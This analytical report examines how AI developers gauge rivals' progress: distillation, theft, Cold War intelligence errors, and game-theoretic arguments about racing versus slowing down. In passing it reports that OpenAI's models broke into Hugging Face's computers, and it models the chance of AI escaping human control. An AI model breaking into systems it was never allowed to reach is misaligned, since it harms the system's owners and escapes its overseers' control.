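Some developers get a rival's outputs through third parties. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. Companies also sell training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on, such as repairing a faulty program. According to ChinaTalk, frontier developers pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, and the sellers often offer them to more buyers at far lower prices months later. A later buyer learns which skills the first customers were working on, but not how well their models scored. The newsletter calls such purchases, along with distillation and other borrowed advances, "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another.

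A cloud provider can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses, which matters when the two are competitors. SpaceX, the owner of xAI, has agreed to supply computing power to Anthropic, so it now knows something about a rival's capacity. Contracts normally restrict what a supplier may do with such knowledge, and SpaceX could not tell from the amount of computing power how good Anthropic's next model is. An investor with stakes in two developers would hear about their budgets and launch dates, but probably from executives who were trying to raise money and had reason to sound confident.

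Outside testers come closest to having the information a leader needs. An institute that tested two developers' unreleased models with the same methods could compare them directly. But the comparison would be of little use to either developer unless both let the institute share it, and a developer can refuse to take part. According to Chen and Li, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute before release.

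Leaks reach rivals within days, but they are usually about plans or problems. The Reuters report about Z.ai's chip shortage, for example, did not reveal how strong the postponed models were. Leakers also choose what to disclose, and may want to attract investors or embarrass a manager.

### Theft and state intelligence

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of information about hardware. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, took thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reports that the pages covered Google's own AI chips, as well as graphics processors and networking equipment. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that proposed to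 train large AI models, and prosecutors said he planned to replicate and improve on Google's computing platform.

A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Business Today (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

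A competitor with Ding's documents would have known much more about how to build a computing system for training large models, but not how good Google's best model was. It could have inferred little about that from designs for chips and networks, even new ones. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model and measure its performance exactly. Most hackers get much less. Those who steal customers' access keys, as several groups in Anthropic's September report did, can use only what the customer was already paying for.

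Published government intelligence is also mainly about methods and supplies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He also said that the company had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used more such chips in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. If true, these claims help explain how Moonshot built K3, but they don't show how capable the model it was working on next was.

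Even the claim about K3 is disputed. The Insider reports that K3 sometimes called itself Claude, which is consistent with distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's writing on the internet. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that some researchers objected to the lack of evidence, while others credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. In its September account, Anthropic says Moonshot sent its requests overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. This supports the general accusation more than the detail about Fable.

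On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted. Some of the activity dated from late 2024, so it was nearly two years old when rivals could read about it. The agencies' strongest claim about the Chinese state's role was that the activity was "likely with Chinese government awareness". Governments can brief companies privately and much sooner, but the public cannot judge how good those briefings are.

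Kratsios offered one judgement about capability, arguing in April that what distilled models can do may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This was a prediction about the companies' released models from an official making a case against those companies.

### Where lawful intelligence ends

American trade-secret law lets companies discover things independently and take apart a product they obtained honestly. A developer may therefore buy access to a rival's model, test it and publish the scores. It may also hire the rival's staff and, on Lin's reasoning, ask them about their past work. It may not induce the new hires to hand over secrets or knowingly use secrets they have stolen.

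Distillation, or training a model on a rival's outputs, is harder to classify. Where theft ends and standard industry practice begins was a question raised in Fortune (2026) in February. Distillation that violates the rival's terms of service is at least a breach of contract. Opening accounts with false identities or stolen bank cards is fraud, regardless of how the developer uses the outputs. Anthropic's critics point out that music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

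Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other openly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, but Anthropic told the senators that antitrust rules make it harder for American developers to exchange information. The information they share helps them recognise fraudulent accounts but reveals little about their unreleased models.

### How secrecy changes the view of the lead

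Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and both try to detect and block attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. These measures protect methods much better than they hide capability, because a customer still sees whether the answer is right and, in programming work, which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

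Other measures do make a released model harder to judge. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer that follows the rules has to rely on other people's test results. American developers, by contrast, can download most leading Chinese models and study them indefinitely. Safeguards can also hide what a model can do. Z.ai tried to learn from Fable's hacking abilities, but Fable's protections degraded the results so much that Z.ai gave up and used Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model instead.

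Keeping a model inside the company hides far more, because rivals can neither test it nor distil it until its release.

The three American agencies have suggested going further, by subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would get worse answers too. The altered answers would also mislead any rival that was using the same accounts to measure the leader's model, causing it to underestimate the leader and overestimate its own chance of overtaking.

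## Why leaders misjudge rivals' progress

A leader can misjudge a rival badly even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Real estimates often lean one way, unlike those in the example of the nine-month lead, where errors in either direction were equally likely. They lean because people reason in predictable ways about what they can't see, and some gain from a particular answer. The clearest evidence comes from the 1940s and 1950s, when American officials overestimated a German atomic bomb project and a Soviet missile force, and expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. The record on AI is much shorter and consists mostly of public remarks.

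### What pushes estimates up

A planner who fears being overtaken has good reason to prepare for the worst case, but others can easily mistake it for the most likely case. In the nine-month example, an analyst could report that the company was 95 per cent sure of leading by at least four months. If the chief executive takes four months as the analyst's best guess and subtracts the five-month safety margin again, the company will plan as though the follower were a month ahead.

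American missile forecasts had a similar flaw. Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the forecasts gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build rather than the number it was likely to build. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates did not present Congress with an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably do until January 1960.

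Analysts also tend to assume that a rival wants what they would want and works as they would, a habit known as mirror-imaging. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) cites a 1955 forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The forecasters assumed that the Soviets would follow the American lead and build a large fleet, although they had little experience with long-range bombing. By early 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviets to have about 135 that summer.

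A rival's silence is easy to read as hidden success, but how much it reveals depends on how often the rival would be silent anyway. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has made a breakthrough. A rival with a breakthrough would stop publishing 90 per cent of the time, and a rival without one would do so 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it had nothing to report. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, silence should raise the chance of a breakthrough to

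(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27 per cent.

An alarming estimate can also help the people who make it, such as an armed service asking for money or a company arguing against regulation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race with China. They compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

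### What pushes estimates down

Leaders who look down on a rival find it easy to dismiss evidence of its success. Even after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, American scientists and officials preferred explanations that gave Soviet science little credit, and American intelligence on foreign science stayed weak well into the 1950s.

A leader can also underestimate a rival by judging it by its released products. In the nine-month example, this mistake would make the lead look like 11 months.

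Leaders can also easily overlook a follower's shortcuts. The leader had to find out whether a method would work at all, and it spent resources on attempts that failed. A follower knows that the method works and may be able to copy it. A leader that estimates the follower's timetable from its own history will therefore expect the follower to take longer than it does. Mirror-imaging can make a leader either overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress.

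### American forecasts and their outcomes

The missile figures below come from the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and its 1961 revision, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, and from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), a once-secret CIA history. The board brought together the CIA and the other intelligence services. The account of the Soviet bomb draws mainly on Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

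| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton, June 1942 | Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 | Germany never built one |
| CIA, July 1948 | First Soviet atomic bomb most probably in mid-1953 | Test on 29 August 1949 |
| Intelligence Board, February 1960 | 140 to 200 Soviet long-range missile launchers in mid-1961 | 4 |
| Intelligence Board, February 1960 | 350 to 450 in mid-1963 | 91 |
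| US Air Force, February 1960 | 640 in mid-1963 | 91 |
| Intelligence Board, September 1961 | 75 to 125 in mid-1963 | 91 |

### The German bomb

Compton, a physicist who led the Chicago part of the American bomb project, had no intelligence about Germany. He reasoned that if the Germans knew what his scientists knew, they could have bombs a year before the Americans. His fear seems to have been sincere, but it also supported his case for speeding up the American project.

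The Germans knew about the same possibilities as the Americans. But they thought that a bomb would take an immense effort and that anyone else was unlikely to succeed, so they stopped giving it priority at about the time the Americans moved from research to production. Each side expected the other to judge the problem as it did, so the Americans overestimated the Germans' progress and the Germans underestimated the Americans'.

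By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely. But he wrote in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while contrary evidence remained. This standard is almost impossible to meet, because an intelligence service can always have missed something.

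The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, supplied the missing proof. It captured most of the key German scientists, uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring. Steury remarks in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but the Alsos findings contradict this.

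The Manhattan Project's leaders had begun the work to deter Germany, but by the time they had better information about German progress, they planned to use the bomb on Japan, so the project continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that there was no race with Germany. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of the project's scientists later blamed inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress for much of its lack of caution. For Germany, that criticism fits 1944 better than 1942, when the United States and Germany were in similar positions.

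### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and soon after launched the first two satellites. Late that year, the CIA forecast 100 Soviet missiles by 1960 and Air Force intelligence forecast 500, according to the Arms Control Association.

A shortage of tests was the first sign that these figures were too high. In November 1958, a panel of experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959. When the panel met again that August, it had seen only 15 and concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. The Intelligence Board accepted this but still assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first long-range missile widely, because testing continued. But the missile was large, hard to handle and impossible to keep fuelled for long, so Soviet leaders built only a handful of launchers and waited for a smaller successor.

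In the spring of 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Air Force intelligence inferred that the Americans were failing to find the others. CIA analysts granted that American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. But they had estimated from the American missile programme that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could not explain how work on that scale had left so few traces.

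The analysts' reasoning was sound even though the photographs were patchy. Suppose the planes had covered a fifth of the likely areas and launch sites were scattered at random. The chance of missing a single site would have been 80 per cent, but the chance of missing all of ten sites would have been only 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). The comparison with American methods helped because the analysts used it to predict what they should see, not to guess what Soviet leaders wanted.

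The dispute lasted partly because many people had a stake in it. The board's August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual armed services. The Air Force consistently gave the highest numbers, and Senator John F. Kennedy relied on them in his presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also contributed to the dispute by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In June 1959, two CIA analysts accepted his claim that mass production had begun.

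The Army and the Navy also had interests, yet their lower forecasts were the most accurate. An estimator's stake in the answer is therefore a good reason to check the estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong.

Two sources largely settled the matter: satellite photographs, which became available in August 1960, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA that the gap was a hoax. In September 1961 the board cut its estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still believed there were about 50. British analysts had made more accurate estimates from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that the Americans erred more because of their assumptions than because of their evidence. But the British did poorly at estimating Soviet medium-range missiles.

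### The Soviet bomb of 1949

American analysts had earlier made the opposite mistake. The July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one ten months before that date. According to the National Security Archive, analysts were still forecasting a bomb in mid-1953 after the test had taken place, three days before President Truman announced it.

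The analysts based their estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor like the one the United States had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test, so the analysts added the same interval to June 1947 and got January 1950. They called this date the "absolute lower limit" and meant it as a worst case, but the Soviet test came earlier because they had misjudged how far the Soviet Union had already progressed.

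That belief came from estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed very little in the Soviet Union. But in 1947 an informant at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported shipments of 30 tons of purified calcium a month, when total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the amount implied that Soviet factories might be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noted the calcium but concluded that the programme was going badly, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked the ore for a programme of that size, when in fact mines in the Urals were already supplying usable ore.

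Steury adds that the analysts did not account for the help the Soviet Union got from espionage, German scientists and published American information, or for its certainty that a bomb could work. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the responsible CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the Soviet Union surprised Washington again in 1953 with a thermonuclear weapon, nine months after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb.

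### Claims about AI rivals before and after DeepSeek R1

Prominent American statements from 2024 described China as a serious competitor but included little about how close it was. Rendall and colleagues cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, who argued that summer that the United States needed "a healthy lead" so that it could use part of it for safety. Neither statement included an estimate of the gap in months that could be checked against later measurements.

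DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was cheaper than its American competitors, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Technology shares fell. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 an "impressive model", and President Trump called it "a wakeup call for our industries". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek* records that many commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", while others thought this was an overreaction.

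The alarmed commentators were partly right about DeepSeek's efficiency. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the company had trained an impressive model with fewer chips than expected. But its stated training cost made it look more efficient than it was. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, points out that the figure left out the purchase of thousands of Nvidia chips, and says the company had acquired 10,000 A100s and a cluster of 50,000 H800s.

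Those who concluded that China had caught up were also comparing the wrong models. The public could only compare R1 with o1, because OpenAI had not yet released o3, which was stronger and which Altman could already compare with R1. This could lead people who had underestimated DeepSeek before January to overestimate it afterwards.

Within days, Amodei called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, was not quite as good as a version of Claude seven to ten months older. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that the version of Claude he had praised for its coding was more recent, and suggested that Chinese models might soon take the lead.

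Amodei had reasons both to understate and to overstate DeepSeek's progress. As the head of a competing company, he gained if customers thought DeepSeek was behind. But he was also campaigning for stricter controls on chip exports to China, which would have been easier to justify if DeepSeek seemed more threatening. He argued that the controls had become more important even though others were exaggerating the threat.

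Several of these claims, and some later ones, are specific enough to compare with measurements of released models:

| Date | Claim about Chinese models | What measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei: V3 slightly worse than an American model 7 to 10 months older | Close to the average gap of 7 months |
| After Amodei's essay | *Anthropic CEO*: might soon take the lead | At least 4 months behind until the end of 2025 |
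| January 2026 | Hassabis: maybe only 6 months behind | About right |
| July 2026, before Kimi K3 | American officials and company heads: 6 to 12 months behind | The upper half of the range was too long |
| July 2026, after Kimi K3 | Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce: a couple of weeks behind | Too short for hacking, where K3 was well behind |

This small sample shows no consistent bias. The two claims that overestimated Chinese companies both followed an impressive Chinese release, and the most complacent estimate came just before one. None of the claims concerns another American company's unreleased models, which are much harder for outsiders to check.

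*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* states there is evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI progress. But there seems to be no systematic study comparing dated estimates by AI leaders and officials with later measurements. Such a study would also need their private estimates, since a chief executive may give investors and the board different estimates.

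There is a stronger case that China's intentions have been exaggerated. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. China's companies could be six months behind and still not be trying to reach superintelligence first, just as the Soviet Union could have built hundreds of missiles by 1961 but chose not to.

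### Which error to expect

Americans overestimated their rivals when they had to guess what a secretive government had decided to do. They underestimated the Soviet Union when it was repeating something the United States had already done, and when they counted on a shortage to hold it back.

Three famous cases can't establish a rule that leaders overestimate their rivals, and later Soviet deployments don't fit such a rule neatly. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, the United States underestimated how many missiles and other delivery vehicles the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for far longer than it had overestimated them. He called the belief that the United States always overestimated a "myth" and said it had grown during the years of underestimation.

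Still, the distinction is useful for AI. A follower that can query the leader's released models is repeating known achievements, so the leader will probably expect it to catch up later than it does, particularly if the leader bases its estimate on chips, as the CIA based its estimate on uranium. For example, the estimate based on computing power put China about 13 months behind, roughly twice the measured gap. Overestimates are more likely when the leader is asking whether a silent rival has gone beyond anything yet demonstrated, and when the people answering would benefit from alarm.

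American companies hire one another's researchers, so they are less likely to misunderstand how their competitors work or to despise them. They are more likely to make the mistake of judging a competitor by its latest release.

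## Racing as a precaution against being overtaken

A leader has to choose its speed before it has reliable estimates of its rivals' progress. One option, precautionary racing, is to keep developing at full speed in case the lead is shorter than it looks. A leader can accept that haste is dangerous and still choose this option if it thinks coming second is more dangerous.

### The argument and the people who make it

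The argument runs as follows:

1. The leader does not know how long its lead is.
2. If a rival overtakes it, the leader may never regain first place.
3. Losing first place for good would do more harm than losing the time that a slowdown would give to safety work.
4. The leader should therefore keep going at full speed.

General Groves reasoned much like this in 1944, when he refused to rule out a German bomb while any evidence still pointed to one. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company did not build it, he wrote, others would do so "nearly as fast", and if all the companies in democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He was sure that rivals would use any long delay to catch up, so his argument doesn't depend on doubt about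 the lead.

He was also explicit about the danger of losing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming China as the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, and writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He put AI companies themselves in the next tier of risk.

Amodei wanted to deny authoritarian countries advanced chips for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He doubted that the buffer could last longer, because those countries would eventually make their own chips. The "healthy lead" that Aschenbrenner wanted had the same purpose. Both plans involve racing first and slowing down later, so the leader has to decide at some point that its lead is long enough. It may never decide that if it can't be sure how long its lead is.

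President Trump has put the case more bluntly, in a claim quoted by Rendall and colleagues: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a warning from the researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three wrote that officials who found it unacceptable to fall behind might tolerate a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI.

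By the autumn of 2026, several company leaders were arguing for restraint. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, Altman said the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing at all costs absurd. But AI executives and researchers were mostly asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. A leader that races for fear of being overtaken can still support this, because a slowdown that binds everyone equally leaves it in front.

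In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. He still thought that refusing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. The first reason he gave for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. That rapid progress is a reason to think the danger has grown, but it is little evidence of how far ahead anyone is.

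### Weighing disaster against defeat

A leader can compare the two dangers by multiplying the probability of each by its cost. Suppose it is considering a slowdown that would cost it *d* months of its lead. It should slow down only if

*r* × *H* > P(*L* < *d*) × *K*.

On the left, *r* is the amount by which the slowdown would reduce the probability of a disaster, and *H* is the harm a disaster would do. On the right, P(*L* < *d*) is the probability that the lead is shorter than *d* months, and *K* is the harm from being overtaken.

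Take a six-month slowdown that would reduce the probability of disaster by 5 percentage points, and suppose that disaster and being overtaken would be equally bad. The leader should then slow down only if the chance of being overtaken is below 5 per cent. If its estimate of the lead follows a bell curve, the chance depends on the expected lead and the standard deviation:

| Expected lead | Standard deviation | Chance that the lead is under 6 months | Decision |
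|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 16% | Race |
| 9 months | 1 month | 0.1% | Slow down |
| 7 months | 1 month | 16% | Race |
| 5 months | 1 month | 84% | Race |
| 5 months | 3 months | 63% | Race |

In the strongest case for precautionary racing, a leader expects a nine-month lead but could easily be wrong by three months, so it should race. If it could narrow its typical error to one month, it should slow down, even though its lead and the danger of AI would be the same.

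A pessimistic bias can have the same effect as ignorance. Suppose the true lead is nine months and the leader's typical error in estimating it is only one month, but its analysts have subtracted a two-month safety margin without saying so. The leader believes it is seven months ahead, calculates a 16 per cent chance of being overtaken, and races when it should slow down.

However, greater uncertainty about the lead supports racing only when the leader expects its lead to be longer than the slowdown. A leader that expects to be only five months ahead will probably lose first place if it slows down for six. Greater uncertainty makes it more likely that the lead is long enough after all, so the chance of being overtaken falls from 84 to 63 per cent. If the leader thought disaster and being overtaken equally bad, it should still race. But if it thought disaster 14 times as bad, the break-even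 chance of being overtaken would be 70 per cent, so it should race if it were fairly sure how long its lead was and slow down if it were not.

The leader can also choose a shorter slowdown, which may be worthwhile even when a longer one is not. If the benefit is proportional to the length of the slowdown, two months would reduce the probability of disaster by 1.7 percentage points. With an expected lead of nine months and a standard deviation of three, the chance of being overtaken would be about 1 per cent, so a two-month slowdown would be worthwhile, though a six-month one would not. After two months, the leader could reassess its rivals and decide whether to continue.

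The same rule applies to Amodei's plan to withhold chips. If chip controls lengthened the expected lead from nine months to twelve without adding uncertainty, the chance of being overtaken during a six-month slowdown would fall to about 2 per cent, low enough for the leader to slow down.

The 5 points is the least supported number in the example. A developer can compare its released models with a rival's, but nobody has measured how much six months of safety work would reduce the probability of a disaster, so two leaders with the same estimate of their lead could apply the rule honestly and make opposite choices.

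### Where the argument is vulnerable

The example favours racing by assuming that disaster and defeat are equally bad for the leader. If AI escaped human control, the leader would suffer along with everyone else. With a 16 per cent chance of being overtaken, the leader should slow down if it thinks disaster is more than about three times as bad as defeat. If it thinks they are equally bad, it should refuse even a slowdown that would reduce the probability of disaster by 15 percentage points. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned about this attitude.

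How bad it is to lose also depends on who wins. An American company might think a disaster would be ten times as bad as losing to another American company, but no worse than losing to China. With the same estimate of its lead, it would slow down if its closest rival were American but race if that rival were Chinese.

A leader may also think that its rival is more likely to cause a disaster. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If so, a careless rival in first place would be worse than a careful one.

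An example with invented numbers shows how much more dangerous than the leader a rival would have to be to justify racing. Suppose that defeat is a loss of 1 unit, disaster is a loss of 10, and a racing leader has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Racing then has an expected loss of 2 units. If the leader slows down for six months, it has an 84 per cent chance of staying in front, with the risk of disaster reduced to 15 per cent, and a 16 per cent chance of falling behind a rival that is still racing. If that rival is as dangerous as the leader was at full speed, slowing down is better, with an expected loss of 1.7 units. Racing becomes the better choice only if the rival's chance of causing a disaster exceeds about 40 per cent, twice the leader's. Leaders may too readily believe that a rival is this dangerous, since every developer can think of itself as the careful one.

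The claim that a lost lead could never be regained is stronger for states than for companies. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues consider that fear reasonable. But they cite analysts who expect espionage to make any country's advantage short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect a rival's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also point out that winning carries risks, because an American monopoly could help a dictator come to power in the United States.

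The lead among companies has already changed hands several times. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi doubts that Anthropic makes such sacrifices consistently. He also argues that Anthropic could lead its competitors into better safety practices by example, as it hopes to do, from second place or while sharing first.

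A faster follower will pass the leader whether or not the leader slows down, so the rule should count only the extra chance of defeat that slowing down adds. If the leader in the main example had a 12 per cent chance of losing first place within the relevant period even at full speed, slowing down would add only 4 percentage points, and the leader should slow down.

The rule also leaves out the danger that a state's lead could provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started wars to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think either country might risk attacking if it could see the other's AI improving itself very quickly.

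Finally, the rule treats the rival's speed as fixed. If the rival might slow down too, the chance of being overtaken falls. In the main example, the leader should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 70 per cent likely to do the same, which would leave the lead intact. Racing can also make rivals speed up. Zvi objects that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence induces others to race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the idea of a race takes hold. If rivals speed up in response, racing protects the leader less.

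### A model of two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If the winner raced, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, in which case both states lose *C*. A state that pauses takes every precaution but can still win, so "pause" here is closer to careful development.

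The state ahead by a capability gap of Δ wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

if both make the same choice. The symbol σ stands for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build it. When σ is small, a slight advantage almost decides the race. A state that races against a pausing rival gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability.

Four situations can result. If a disaster would be severe enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it would be mild enough, both race, and this is most likely when they are almost level. Between these extremes, either each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, or the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

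Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a pause rational in more cases. The model's formulas give the following minimum costs of disaster, as multiples of the value of a safe win, at which a state would pause even if its rival raced and the winner took everything:

| State's position | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Behind by 0.3 | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| Ahead by 0.3 | Would pause at any cost | 0.2 |

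Two evenly matched states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if they both race. If one of them pauses, its chance drops to 18 per cent when σ is 0.1 but only to 32 per cent when σ is 0.2, so pausing reduces a state's chances less when there is more uncertainty about what it takes to win. For a state that is well ahead, greater uncertainty slightly favours racing, because it is more likely to lose its advantage by chance. The bell-curve example has the same pattern.

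The value of second place also matters. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the minimum cost for two states that are level in the race, with σ = 0.1, would fall from 8.9 to 5.9.

None of this refutes precautionary racing, because σ does not measure uncertainty about the lead, and both states in the model know the gap exactly. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to future work, but conjecture that it would also allow more room for a pause. The example in which a nine-month lead becomes less certain suggests that this conjecture would not hold for every leader.

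The results also depend on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose in light of expert surveys. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent or more. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

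### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simple technology race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

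The player who had advanced further won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and 58 per cent of the choices were unsafe. About 56 per cent were unsafe in both the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and the group with a maximum of 90, although the researchers had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would be more cautious at 90. A group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, added later, chose unsafe development somewhat more often, at 64 per cent. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task was not related to how often they chose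 unsafe development, though the researchers had predicted that it would be.

The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game, a player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose safely would win the whole prize. Even if the maximum risk was 90 per cent, that player would face only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

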